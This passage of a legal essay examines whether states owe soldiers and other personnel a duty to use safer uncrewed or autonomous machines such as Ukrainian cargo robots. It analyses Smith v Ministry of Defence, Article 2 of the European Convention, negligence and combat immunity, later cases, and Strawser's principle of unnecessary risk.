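# Do States Owe Their Own Personnel a Legal Duty to Deploy Safer Autonomous Systems?

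## The question and the legal terms it uses

States send soldiers, police officers, bomb-disposal crews and rescue workers into places where some of them die. Private employers do the same with miners and people who clean inside storage tanks. Machines can now do part of this work. Once a machine can do a dangerous job at lower risk, does the state or employer have a legal duty to its own people to use it? No court appears to have answered this question directly. Much of the relevant law comes from Britain and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, while much of the recent experience with the machines comes from the war in Ukraine.

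### One supply run

Large trucks can carry ammunition, water and batteries only as far as a distribution point in the rear. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how soldiers then move the load to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry it on foot. Each transfer shrinks the load and leaves a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can spot. By 2025 the zone in which drones attack anything that moves had grown to 15 or 20 kilometres deep, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judged that getting in and out of front-line positions had become the most dangerous task. In Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine's front now*, a Ukrainian brigade commander reports that pickups no longer reach the forward positions, so soldiers walk and ground robots take the worst runs.

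A ground robot of this sort is a small wheeled or tracked vehicle with nobody aboard. When a mine or a drone destroys one, the army loses a vehicle and its load. In April 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to move front-line supply to such robots where possible, to reduce the risk to its personnel, according to the news site The Insider.

Suppose that in a future British operation a commander sends a driver down the same road in a pickup, and a drone kills the driver. The Armed Forces Compensation Scheme, which pays without proof of fault, would normally give the driver's partner and children an income. The family wants to know whether it can also claim damages and a ruling that the Ministry of Defence broke the law by sending a person. The example is British because the leading authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), which allowed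 the relatives of soldiers who died in Iraq, two of them drivers, to take their claims about equipment to trial.

### To consider, to buy, to use

The family's prospects depend heavily on what exactly the ministry failed to do.

If nobody at the ministry ever looked into whether a robot could make supply runs, the complaint is that the ministry owed its drivers a duty to consider safer machines. That means finding out what exists, testing it for the job and having a reason for keeping crewed vehicles. This duty leaves the decision with the ministry. A judge can enforce it by checking whether anyone did this work, without deciding whether the robot was worth the money.

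If the ministry considered the robots but spent the money on something else, the family would have to argue that it had a duty to buy them, which is a much larger claim than a duty to consider them. The judge would have to find that no reasonable ministry could have left the robots out of its budget, even though the same money may have gone on armour or helicopters that kept other soldiers alive.

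The robots may also have been in a depot a few kilometres away, and the commander sent the driver anyway. The claim then rests on a duty to use what the army already owns, so most of the argument about money no longer applies. The dispute is instead about the commander's judgment, perhaps made in a few minutes while a platoon was running out of ammunition, and courts are very reluctant to second-guess such decisions.

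"A duty to deploy" could mean any of these duties, and every argument that follows depends on which one a claimant means. The duty to consider is probably the easiest to establish but the least useful to this family, which would still have to show that proper consideration would have put a robot on that road on that day. The duty to use seems most natural where the state has already conceded the main point, as Ukraine's ministry arguably did in April 2026 when it gave the safety of its personnel as the reason for the change. But a policy is not a legal right, and the words "where possible" leave a commander a lot of discretion.

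### Which machines

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, including choosing some of its own actions, without a person directing each step. A remotely operated system is a machine that a person steers from a distance. News reports use "robot" for both, but in April 2026 most of the ground vehicles they described were still remotely operated, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Any autonomy they had served narrow purposes, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. A remotely operated vehicle needs a constant link to its operator. Jamming, bad weather or a hill can break a radio link. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, but it limits how far the vehicle can go, and a blast can cut it.

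By the end of November some units had gone further. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reported on a ground robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, which freed its crew to watch for mines and drones. InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article on what appears to be the same run, reports that the robot drove itself for more than 90 per cent of the route and that an operator took over in front of dense vegetation. It adds that AI can so far handle, on average, only 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes. A few days later, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) described another brigade's test of autonomous navigation during a combat mission.

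The difference between remotely operated and autonomous vehicles may not matter to the dead driver's family, because either would have saved the driver by leaving the cab empty. A claim that the state had to deploy an autonomous system must also show that autonomy removes danger that remote control leaves in place. There is a decent argument that it does. A remotely operated vehicle that loses its link may strand its load, and then someone has to go out after all. An operator using a cable or a weak radio also has to stay fairly close. The Lowy Institute noted that each mission typically took a team of soldiers to supervise and support it, whereas the Ukrainian unit in the November test hopes to have one operator run a whole group of robots. But these hopes are based on a handful of tests, so a claimant who could argue for a remotely operated vehicle would be unwise to rest the case on an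 autonomous one.

The other distinction is between lethal and non-lethal systems. Ulgen's *Pre-deployment Common Law Duty of Care and Article 36 Obligations* defines autonomous weapons by their critical functions, which are acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets without human input or oversight. Mine-hunting boats, cargo carriers and robots that inspect fuel tanks in place of workers may be highly autonomous, and a self-driving cargo carrier can run somebody over, but none of these machines selects or attacks people as targets.

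Whether a machine is armed is a poor guide to whether it is autonomous. In July 2026 Ukrainian forces landed a ground robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast, but Bidochko describes the gun as a remotely operated module. Such missions are rare. In one brigade that Bidochko cites, roughly 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation. A duty to protect personnel would therefore typically concern an unarmed machine. Much of the public argument about "killer robots" is irrelevant to that case, but it becomes relevant when the safer machine is armed.

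### The right to life

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe, and the Human Rights Act 1998 lets people enforce most of its rights in British courts. Article 2 of the Convention begins: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." Most obviously, this means that a state must not kill people intentionally and unlawfully. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg also interprets it as imposing a positive obligation, which is a duty to act to protect a right. Under Article 2, the state must take appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of people within its jurisdiction, whoever or whatever threatens them.

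The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) divides this positive obligation into two duties. The first, which lawyers call the systemic duty, is to have a regulatory framework that protects life. In the military setting, it can extend to training and equipment in general. The second, the operational duty, is to take practical steps when particular people face a real and immediate risk to life. It arises only if the authorities knew or ought to have known of the risk. A state breaches it by failing to take measures within its powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid the risk.

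In the supply run example, the systemic duty concerns how the army generally chose between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, including whether it had rules for that choice and had trained anyone to apply them. The operational duty concerns the risk on this road in this week. If drones had hit two pickups there since Monday, the risk to the next driver was clearly real and immediate, and the dispute would be about what the commander could reasonably have done about it.

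The operational duty is one of means, so a state that responds sensibly to a known risk does not breach it merely because someone dies. Courts also may not interpret the duty in a way that places an impossible or disproportionate burden on authorities, which have to set priorities with finite resources. Article 2 does not guarantee absolute safety in a dangerous activity. Applying these limits takes a good deal of judgment, so a claimant and a ministry could accept everything in the guide and still disagree about the driver's case.

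Article 2 also imposes a procedural duty to investigate alleged breaches effectively. In *Smith*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that failures to provide soldiers with the equipment they needed to protect life should not be immune from that scrutiny. A family might therefore obtain a public account of why no robot made the run, even without winning damages.

### Negligence and the employer

Negligence is the part of the common law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A claimant has to prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the claimant suffered harm, and the breach caused the harm.

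- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, meaning a legal relationship that obliges one party to take reasonable care for the other's safety. When a situation is new, English judges have asked whether it would be fair, just and reasonable to impose one.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of care, which is how much care the duty demands in the circumstances.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach.
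- **Loss.** The claimant suffered damage that the law compensates. For a bereaved family this is mostly the income and support that the dead person would have provided.

Loss is clear in the driver's case, but causation is harder to prove. InternetUA reports that ground robots on active parts of the Ukrainian front typically survive only three or four missions. A ministry's lawyers would ask what would have happened once the robot was destroyed, since a driver might have gone anyway if the platoon still needed its ammunition. The family would answer that even one successful robot run removes one human journey, and that here it would have been the journey on which the driver died.

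It is usually easy to establish that an employer owes its employees a duty of care. The common law has long required employers to take reasonable care to provide competent colleagues, proper equipment and a safe system of work. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 puts the British state in the same position as a private employer towards its staff. For forty years, another section barred most claims by members of the armed forces. Parliament repealed that bar in 1987 but kept a power to revive it, which no government had used when the UK Supreme Court decided *Smith*.

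Workplace safety statutes apply alongside negligence law and are enforced mainly through inspections and prosecutions. Their usual British test is what is "reasonably practicable", which requires an employer to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test is more demanding than ordinary reasonableness, and it matters most to the miner and the tank cleaner.

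Soldiers, unlike the miner, face the rule of combat immunity, which bars negligence claims for acts or omissions in active operations against an enemy. The majority in *Smith* read the rule narrowly, so it does not necessarily cover pre-deployment decisions, meaning choices about training or about the design, purchase or fitting of equipment that are made before contact with the enemy.

This affects the three duties differently. The order that sent the driver out was part of an active operation, so a claim based on the duty to use the robots in the depot faces the immunity. A claim over a decision in London two years earlier not to buy any robots may well escape it, but would face the objection that defence spending is a matter for ministers and Parliament. A claim that the state failed, in peacetime and for no particular reason, to consider robots at all is the least exposed to either problem.

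### The positions

On one view, the right to life obliges a state to take its people out of a known danger once a safer machine is reasonably available. A second view is that negligence and workplace safety law impose this duty, because a careful employer does not keep sending people to do what an available machine would do more safely. Ulgen raises a version of this argument for autonomous weapons, asking whether governments owe a duty of care when they decide to develop, test and buy them. Opponents hold that no enforceable duty exists, because judges are the wrong people to decide how an army equips itself and fights. Solomou's *Case Comment* (2013) explains that Lord Mance and Lord Wilson, dissenting in *Smith*, would have struck out every claim mainly for this kind of reason. Others accept that the state owes something to its own personnel but hold that its obligations to civilians limit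 or override it, since a machine that spares the driver may cause risk transfer, meaning that it reduces the danger to the state's own people but increases it for those who live along the road.

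## What the Smith litigation decided and left open

*Smith* [2013] UKSC 41 is the starting point for arguing that the British state should have given a soldier safer equipment. The soldiers and families in that case won the right to take the Ministry of Defence to trial, but no trial ever decided whether the ministry had failed them. Lawyers can therefore learn a good deal from the judgment about which claims a court may hear, but very little about what a careful ministry has to do.

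### A tank at a dam

Lord Hope's majority judgment in the UK Supreme Court began with an incident of friendly fire. In the early hours of 25 March 2003, during the British offensive to take Basra, several Challenger II tanks from the Royal Regiment of Fusiliers battle group were waiting at a dam, positioned so that the enemy would see as little of them as possible. Another Challenger, serving with the Black Watch, had crossed a canal to stand guard some distance away. At about 12:50 a.m. its commander, Lieutenant Pinkstone, saw two hot spots through his thermal sights and thought they might be people moving in and out of a bunker. He described the location incorrectly to a sergeant, who could not find them. Pinkstone then saw four more hot spots in the same area, and the sergeant gave him permission to fire.

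The hot spots were British soldiers on top of one of the tanks at the dam. The first shell landed short and blew them off it. The second entered the tank, killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke, and injured Trooper Andrew Julien and Lance Corporal Daniel Twiddy. Pinkstone did not know that the Fusiliers' battle group was there. He had also lost his bearings and did not realise he was firing back across the canal.

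### Two Land Rovers in Al Amarah

The other two deaths came after the invasion, when British units based at Camp Abu Naji patrolled the nearby town of Al Amarah under constant threat from insurgents. Some soldiers travelled in Snatch Land Rovers, whose light armour offered limited protection against small-arms fire and no significant protection against roadside bombs. The army also had Warriors, heavily armoured tracked vehicles with room for seven or eight soldiers besides the crew.

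On the evening of 15 July 2005, three Snatches set out to patrol the town. A Warrior escorted them in but did not stay with them. Private Phillip Hewett was driving the lead Snatch, which had no electronic countermeasures to jam insurgents' bombs. At about 1.15 a.m. there was an explosion near the stadium, and Second Lieutenant Richard Shearer, who was riding with Hewett, decided to investigate. Only one road led there. A bomb went off beside the lead vehicle and killed Hewett, Shearer and a third soldier.

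Seven months later, on 28 February 2006, Private Lee Ellis drove a Snatch to the Iraqi police headquarters in the same town, in a patrol with three Warriors and one other Snatch. On the way back a bomb killed him and Captain Richard Holmes. Ellis's vehicle did have a jammer, but it lacked a new part that the judges call only "Element A". Within a few days the army fitted Element A to the other Snatches in the camp.

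### What the claimants said was missing

Allbutt's widow, Twiddy and Julien sued in negligence alone, and they were careful not to blame Pinkstone or anyone else fighting that night. They argued that, long before the invasion, the ministry should have fitted the tanks with a device that automatically confirms whether another vehicle is friend or foe, and with equipment that shows a crew where it is and which way its sights are pointing. That equipment might have helped a commander who was lost. The claimants also complained that the ministry had not trained crews well enough to recognise other vehicles.

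Hewett's mother, Susan Smith, relied on Article 2 of the Convention, the right to life. She argued that the ministry should have given her son's commander better-armoured vehicles, put a Warrior at the head of any patrol inside the town, sent other vehicles ahead to clear the route and supplied jammers that worked against the insurgents' triggers. She also argued that the patrol should not have gone to investigate the explosion. In her view, the ministry already knew of the danger because a roadside bomb had killed Lance Corporal Brackenbury in a Snatch seven weeks earlier.

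Ellis's daughter and sister made a narrower case. They argued that the ministry should have limited his patrol to better-armoured vehicles, or supplied more of them if there were too few, and that no Snatch should have left camp without Element A. Both relied on Article 2, and the daughter also sued in negligence.

Susan Smith's last allegation was that the ministry had failed to use "means other than patrols" against the insurgents. Most of the other complaints concerned the vehicles, devices, escorts or training of people whom the army would have sent out anyway. Here she questioned whether the army needed to send them at all, which is the closest anyone in the litigation came to the argument that the supply driver's family would make about a ground robot.

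It is a weak precedent, though. As Lord Hope summarised it, the allegation did not say what the other means were. He observed that the claims over Hewett's death were broader and less precise than those over Ellis's, then let them all go forward without discussing this one separately. A claimant could fairly say little more than that the court did not strike out the allegation.

### What a strike-out decides

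The claims reached the Supreme Court because the ministry had applied to have them struck out. Under the rules of civil procedure in England and Wales, a judge may strike out a claim that discloses no reasonable grounds for bringing it. The judge normally assumes that the claimant can prove the alleged facts and asks whether the law could then give a remedy. If it could not, the case ends before any witness gives evidence. If the claim survives, the claimant must still prove those facts.

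The ministry had some success at first. In June 2011 Mr Justice Owen struck out the Article 2 claims because the soldiers had died outside the United Kingdom's jurisdiction, and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in *Allbutt Ellis Smith v MOD* in October 2012. But Owen refused to strike out the tank claims and most of the negligence claim over Ellis's death. The Court of Appeal restored the one part of that claim he had struck out, about limiting the patrol to better vehicles, because it thought a court would need to know how and where the army had made the decision before it could say whether combat immunity applied.

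When the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2013, it had to decide whether each claim was bound to fail. This affects how to read much of the majority judgment. For example, when Lord Hope says that Article 2 "could" extend to buying equipment, he means that a judge might find that it does on the right facts.

### Whether the Convention applied in Iraq

Article 1 of the Convention requires states to secure Convention rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". Jurisdiction is mainly territorial. In 2010, in a case brought by a different Mrs Smith, the Supreme Court held by six to three that British soldiers abroad were normally outside the UK's jurisdiction. A year later, the European Court of Human Rights decided in *Al-Skeini* that the Convention protected Iraqi civilians whom British soldiers had killed during security operations.

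All seven judges in 2013 thought this made the earlier ruling untenable. If Britain had jurisdiction over those civilians, it was because its soldiers controlled them on its behalf, and that was possible only because Britain already controlled the soldiers. Lord Hope added that members of the armed forces "relinquish almost total control over their lives to the state", wherever they are serving.

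An older objection was that the Convention's rights apply all together or not at all, and that Britain could not guarantee every one of them to a soldier in Iraq. The Strasbourg court had answered this by accepting that a state's obligations abroad can be "divided and tailored" to the situation. A soldier on patrol in Al Amarah can therefore have the protection of Article 2 without the state having to guarantee every right it would owe at home.

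Lord Hope also doubted that the government could avoid the problem by suspending the Convention during such operations. Article 15 lets a state depart from some of its obligations in a war or emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and he did not think that overseas operations of this kind would normally qualify. The ruling on jurisdiction helps the supply driver's family, since a death on a future overseas operation would no longer fall outside the Convention merely because it happened abroad.

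### How far Article 2 reaches

The majority first conceded to the ministry that a state does not violate Article 2 simply by sending soldiers into danger as part of a force that is properly equipped and able to defend itself, even though some of them will probably die. This makes it harder to use *Smith* to argue for a duty to deploy machines in place of people. In Lord Hope's example the soldier still goes, and Article 2 bears on how well the state has prepared and equipped that soldier. To establish a duty not to send the soldier, a claimant would have to argue that a force with robots in its stores is not "properly equipped" when it sends a driver in a pickup. That may be a reasonable reading, but the majority never had to consider it.

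Lord Hope then explained why Article 2 protection cannot end when soldiers leave their base. Some deaths in service reveal state failures in equipment or planning. He saw no reason why service personnel should not generally have the same protection through training and equipment as the police and fire services. He accepted that the systemic duty could extend to buying equipment before a deployment, and the operational duty to decisions on the ground about providing vehicles.

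But he cautioned that courts should be very slow to question operational decisions that commanders of any rank make on the ground. He also said that buying equipment ultimately depends on how much money the armed services receive and how they divide it, which is a question better suited to politics than to a court. He warned that a decision does not become suitable for judges merely because someone made it far from the battlefield.

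Paragraph 76 of the judgment is his attempt to turn all this into a test, and later courts have treated it as the main guidance. It describes two kinds of decision that will easily fall outside Article 2:

- decisions about training, procurement or the conduct of operations that were "at a high level of command" and closely linked to political judgment and policy;
- things that people did or failed to do while they were actively engaged in direct contact with the enemy.

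Everything else falls in what Lord Hope called the middle ground. There, courts must give the authorities a wide margin of appreciation, meaning latitude to make choices a judge might not have made, without "depriving the article of content". He offered no rule for striking this balance and said it would take judgment on the facts of each case.

In the supply-run example, a decision by ministers to spend the year's money on helicopters instead of ground robots looks like the first kind. An officer who sends a pickup forward while the platoon is under attack comes close to the second, and may fall within it if that officer is also in contact with the enemy. A logistics staff well behind the front might instead hand out its twenty robots once at the start of the tour and never review the allocation, even though drones keep hitting drivers on one road. That case probably falls in the middle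 ground, if anything does, because nobody on the staff was fighting and the allocation seems to involve little political judgment.

The first ground excludes a decision only if it is both high-level and closely linked to policy, so a claimant could argue that a senior officer who never read a trial report was not exercising political judgment. But Lord Hope wrote of decisions that "were or ought to have been taken" at a high level, which helps the ministry. A family complaining that nobody ever considered robots cannot avoid the exclusion merely by pointing out that there was no decision to review, because the court may ask who should have taken it and whether it would have been political. This weakens the duty to consider, which otherwise looks like the easiest of the three duties to establish.

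The majority also expected the families to have difficulty at trial. At paragraph 81 Lord Hope warned the claimants that the trial judge would have to respect the very wide discretion of those who planned and ran the operations, and that the guidance on procurement would apply too. He wrote that it was "far from clear" that either family could show a breach of the duty to take preventive measures.

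### Time to think

Where combat immunity applies, a court cannot hear a negligence claim, so the scope of the immunity mattered greatly to the ministry. The ministry wanted the immunity to cover every act or omission that led to a death in combat, no matter how long before the death it happened. In an earlier case, Owen had extended the immunity only as far as the planning of and preparation for the operation in which the injury occurred.

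Lord Hope thought even that too loose, because it might cover steps far from the fighting in place and time. He held that courts should read the immunity narrowly, and that anyone who wants to extend it must show that this is necessary. None of the older cases had applied it to failures in training and equipment before the fighting started.

Lord Hope reasons at paragraph 95 that when the army is training people, or deciding what to fit to its tanks, there is "time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment". Those making such decisions are far enough from the pressure of battle to owe a duty of reasonable care, provided that the standard takes account of what they are doing. The court therefore ruled that the ministry could not rely on combat immunity against the tank claims.

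This reasoning depends more on whether there was time to think than on where the decision was made. Lord Hope applied it to training in the theatre of war as well as at home, so a decision is not immune just because it was made in Iraq. In the next paragraph, though, he was unsure about Ellis, because some of the alleged failures might have come from local commanders during active operations, and the immunity might cover those. Element A doesn't clearly fit either paragraph. Fitting a part to a jammer sounds like a workshop decision, made with time to think, but the army was fitting the part in a camp under threat, where a commander also had to decide whether patrols could wait until the work was done. The court left the point to be argued on the evidence, which no judge has heard.

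The same uncertainty would apply to robots that have been delivered to a forward base but are not yet in use. On one reading of paragraph 95, the people who unpack them, train operators and decide which units get them first owe the drivers reasonable care. On the other reading, anything done at a base within range of enemy drones is already part of active operations, so that duty does not apply.

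Even where the immunity does not apply, a claimant must persuade the court that it is fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty of care. The ministry argued that it was not. The majority refused to strike out the claims on that ground but left the argument open because they thought it also needed evidence. Lord Hope did say that a court would find a breach more easily in decisions about training or equipment made before deployment than in the actions of an officer in the field when policy decisions higher up had already narrowed the officer's options.

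### The votes

The UK Supreme Court's decision is usually given as four to three, as it is in the court's press summary, with Lords Mance, Wilson and Carnwath dissenting on everything except jurisdiction. However, only Lords Mance and Wilson would have ended all the claims. Lord Carnwath would have struck out the tank claims but did not think the Snatch claims were necessarily excluded. By 2005 major combat had ended, and the families alleged an unjustified failure to take readily available steps against a known and preventable risk.

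| Claim | Law relied on | Result | Judges who would have struck it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger tank (Allbutt, Twiddy, Julien) | Negligence | To trial; combat immunity does not apply | Mance, Wilson, Carnwath |
| Snatch, July 2005 (Hewett) | Article 2 | To trial | Mance, Wilson |
| Snatch, February 2006 (Ellis) | Article 2 and negligence | To trial; combat immunity left open | Mance, Wilson |

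So five of the seven judges were unwilling to say that the claim must fail on the facts most like the supply run. The phrase "readily available" probably mattered a lot to Lord Carnwath, and a family complaining that Britain had never bought any robots could not rely on it.

### The Iraq Inquiry and the settlement

The ministry continued to contest Susan Smith's claim after 2013. According to the BBC's *Mother wins MoD apology over 'Snatch' Land Rover death*, it changed its position because of the Iraq Inquiry, Sir John Chilcot's official investigation into the war, which reported in July 2016. The inquiry found that the ministry had known the Snatch was vulnerable and had for years failed to provide more heavily armoured vehicles. By the BBC's count, Hewett was the ninth of 37 service personnel to die in Snatches in Iraq and Afghanistan.

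Smith had asked the ministry about the vehicles long before that. According to the BBC, the ministry at first replied that those responsible for choosing the Snatch considered it suitable. After a further death, the army sent armoured personnel carriers down roads that had supposedly been too narrow for them. Smith's solicitor, Jocelyn Cockburn, complained that the inquiry had received information that the ministry had told the family was unavailable or too difficult to provide. If that is right, the family had been trying to prove what the ministry failed to consider without the records of its deliberations.

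In August 2017 the ministry settled with Smith, with Ellis's family and with the family of Lance Corporal Kirk Redpath, who had also died in a Snatch. The Defence Secretary, Sir Michael Fallon, wrote to each of them. In his letter to Smith he apologised for the delay in bringing into service other protected vehicles "which could have saved lives", and accepted the inquiry's findings on the Snatch. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2017) repeated the apology publicly and said the forces now had several well-protected patrol vehicles, including the Mastiff and the Ridgback.

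The apology is a considerable admission of fact, because the ministry conceded that safer vehicles could have been there sooner and that the delay may have cost lives. A family would want roughly the same concession about a robot that was not deployed in time. But by settling, the ministry avoided a judgment on liability, and nothing in the apology amounts to an admission that it broke Article 2 or was negligent. The UK Human Rights Blog's *The Round-Up* (2017) concluded that Smith had ensured that the Convention could be used to test the government's promises about equipment in court. She kept that possibility open, but no court has yet tested those promises under the Convention.

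A trial on the Snatch would have forced a judge to choose between two plausible explanations for the vehicle's slow replacement. The first is that it resulted from decisions about budgets and priorities in Whitehall, which would put it beyond Article 2 under paragraph 76. The second is that officials knew of a lethal weakness and let the matter drift, which involves no political judgment. The inquiry's findings, as the BBC reported them, lend some support to the second explanation, but an inquiry does not decide liability. No judge has said how long a delay must last, or how bad the reason for it must be, before it stops counting as policy.

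### The missing satellite phones

The most useful later decision is the Court of Appeal's *Long v Secretary of State for Defence* (2015), which concerned satellite phones. The mother of Corporal Paul Long sought a fresh investigation into his death. A crowd killed him and five other Royal Military Police soldiers at an Iraqi police station in Majar al-Kabir on 24 June 2003. A month earlier, the commander of the local battle group had ordered every patrol to carry an Iridium satellite phone. Phones were in short supply, but the military police could have had one. Their patrols rarely if ever carried one, because somebody mistakenly thought the order did not apply to them.

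In 2014 the Divisional Court, the lower court, had ruled against her. It held that this was human error in the chain of command, and that Article 2 gives soldiers no right to protection from such error. It also cited combat immunity as a reason of principle not to apply Article 2 to combat operations. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Article 2 and combat immunity* (2014) criticised this as the same blanket immunity that the Supreme Court had just rejected.

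The Court of Appeal disagreed with the lower court about Article 2. The Master of the Rolls, giving the judgment, noted that Lord Hope had provided little help on how to decide cases in the middle ground, and suggested an order of questions. A judge should usually first ask whether the complaint is only about one person's mistake or events outside the state's control. If so, Article 2 does not apply. If the state's systems or its control arguably failed, the judge then asks whether holding the state responsible would respect its latitude and avoid an unrealistic burden.

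Patrols here normally went out without a phone, and the army had let its soldiers routinely disregard the order to carry one. That was arguably a failure of the system, whereas a patrol leader who forgot a phone would have made an individual error. The ministry did not try to justify the practice or suggest that anyone had adopted it under pressure. The Master of the Rolls contrasted this with *Smith*, which he called a difficult case because the families there challenged the type of equipment the army had provided.

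His approach to causation would also help many claimants. Under Article 2, a family need not prove that the missing measure would have saved the soldier. It need only show that the state failed to take reasonable measures with "a real prospect of avoiding the deaths". A family could more easily argue under this test than under the stricter one in negligence that the state should have used ground robots, even if they last only three or four missions.

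Mrs Long still lost her claim for an investigation. The judges held that an army board of inquiry, which had taken evidence from 157 witnesses, and a three-week coroner's inquest had together revealed enough about what went wrong. According to Monckton Chambers' *R (Long) v Secretary of State for Defence* (2015), the court also doubted that anyone could learn much more so many years later. Because she had to show only an arguable breach to obtain an investigation, *Long* does not establish an actual one either. The judges did not have to decide the limits of the middle ground because both sides had agreed that the case fell within it.

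*Long* is nonetheless the nearest precedent for robots left in a depot. The resemblance would be close if a British commander ordered that uncrewed vehicles make all the supply runs on a certain road, and units routinely sent drivers anyway. It would be weaker if the order said "where possible", the words that Ukraine's defence ministry used in April 2026, since each crewed run might then be a permitted exception. The reasoning also gives ministries an uncomfortable incentive not to issue such orders. Mrs Long could measure the army against a standard that its own commander had set, but without an order, a family would have to persuade a judge what the standard should have been, which is harder.

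### Claims since 2024

No judgment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have applied paragraph 76 to equipment on operations. The prominent recent claims by service personnel concern noise, including the test cases on military hearing loss that Mr Justice Garnham decided in the High Court in April 2026 (*David Abbott and others -v- Ministry of Defence*). He accepted the claimants' arguments about how to diagnose and measure the damage, according to *Landmark ruling unlocks compensation in military deafness claims* (2026), a report by 12KBW, the chambers of one of the claimants' barristers.

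Jonathan Bevan's case is nearer to the subject because he was testing new equipment for the army. He drove Ajax armoured vehicles between 2017 and 2020 and said that the noise had damaged his hearing. Scottish Legal News' *Former solider has claim for hearing loss arising from vehicle testing role* reports that the ministry admitted breach of duty but disputed causation, and that the court dismissed his claim. The admission fits the distinction in *Smith*, since people who test vehicles for future use have the time for thought that Lord Hope described. The case also complicates the duty to consider safer machines, because the state's own personnel have to test those machines first.

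## The case for a duty under the right to life

*Smith* established that British soldiers keep their right to life on operations abroad, but the judges did not have to decide when that right requires the army to send a machine instead of a soldier. The argument that it sometimes does starts from a moral principle that a philosopher devised to defend the use of drones.

### The principle of unnecessary risk

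In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armies have a duty to fly drones instead of crewed aircraft. He based this on what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. The chosen means must also respect the demands of justice and not make the world worse.

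On this principle, an officer who sends a driver down a dangerous road needs a reason beyond the fact that soldiers' work is dangerous. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, compares the soldier with a police bomb-disposal officer. A police department would be wrong to send a person to defuse a bomb if it had a robot that could do the job.

Most of the disagreement is about the principle's conditions. The "good goal" condition limits the principle to justified wars, so it does not cover a soldier fighting an unjust one. Article 2 is broader because it protects everyone within the state's jurisdiction, and the House of Lords has held that it does not require a government to stay out of an unlawful invasion. A court can therefore consider whether the army protected a soldier properly without first deciding whether the war was just.

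The condition "other things being equal" causes more trouble, because other things rarely are equal. Strawser's conclusion about drones holds only if the military can use them without a significant loss of capability. Jenkins explains that the controversial premise is that using drones usually sacrifices no greater value. Critics dispute it because they say drones harm more civilians or make governments quicker to attack. Jenkins is not persuaded, because he thinks the claim about civilians is far from settled, and that a lower threshold for attacking has to be judged case by case and does not make drones wrong in themselves. Olsthoorn reports a further objection, that armies also use drones where they would never send a pilot. In those cases, the right comparison is between a drone strike and no strike.

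These objections have much less force against an unarmed cargo robot on a road where the army would otherwise send a driver. But other things are still not equal, because the robot may carry less than a pickup, break down, or need an operator whom the unit wants elsewhere, and it costs money that could buy something else. The principle requires a commander to have a good reason for sending the driver, but it doesn't specify how much lost cargo would be enough.

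Strawser did not extend his conclusion to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override the principle. Erich Riesen, then a doctoral student in philosophy, disagreed in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). He proposed that states should avoid exposing soldiers to unnecessary moral and psychological risk as well as lethal risk. Moral risk here means the chance of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful killing. A drone pilot in Nevada is physically safe but can still carry guilt or trauma. Riesen argues that if an autonomous weapon followed the laws of war as well as the average weapon under human control, the state would be obliged to deploy it.

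Riesen says he is offering strong moral reasons rather than an all-things-considered judgment, so "obliged" is probably too strong for what he has shown. He also admits that it is an empirical question whether sharing the blame protects soldiers from psychological harm. His extension matters little to the supply driver's family, because a robot that carries water creates few occasions for guilt. Article 2 protects life, so a claimant who relies on it needs Strawser's original principle more than Riesen's extension.

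### When the state has to act

No European court has adopted Strawser's principle, but the Strasbourg court has developed something similar, mostly in cases that do not involve soldiers.

In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a schoolteacher had become fixated on a pupil, wounded him and shot his father dead. The family said the police should have prevented it. The Strasbourg court accepted that the authorities can have a duty to protect a particular person from someone else's crime, and its judgment established this operational duty and its test of a real and immediate risk. The family lost because the police had never known enough about the risk. An army that keeps losing pickups on one road could not claim the same ignorance.

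In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Grand Chamber applied the duty to a hazard instead of a criminal. Methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and buried the slum dwellings beside it, killing 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger two years earlier. The Turkish government argued that the problem raised difficult questions of social policy and resources. The judges gave it latitude on such questions but still found a breach, partly because a gas-extraction system would have been effective without using too much of the state's money.

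That reasoning helps anyone who wants the state to use a machine. The judges considered whether one identifiable device would have worked and roughly what it would have cost. A claimant can ask a court to assess a cargo robot the same way. A ministry would answer that one ventilation system on one rubbish tip is a much smaller commitment than a fleet of vehicles with operators, spare parts and replacements.

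### A reasonable minimum

The European Court of Human Rights applied the duty to the armed forces in *Stoyanovi v. Bulgaria* (2010). On 27 May 1998, six paratroopers were due to jump from a helicopter during an exercise. The sergeant in charge told the pilots to speed up without specifying a speed. The first man's head passed about 20 centimetres from the left rear tyre. Rosen Stoyanov, an instructor with 450 jumps, jumped four seconds later, hit the tyre, fell unconscious to the ground and died. The next man also hit the tyre and died.

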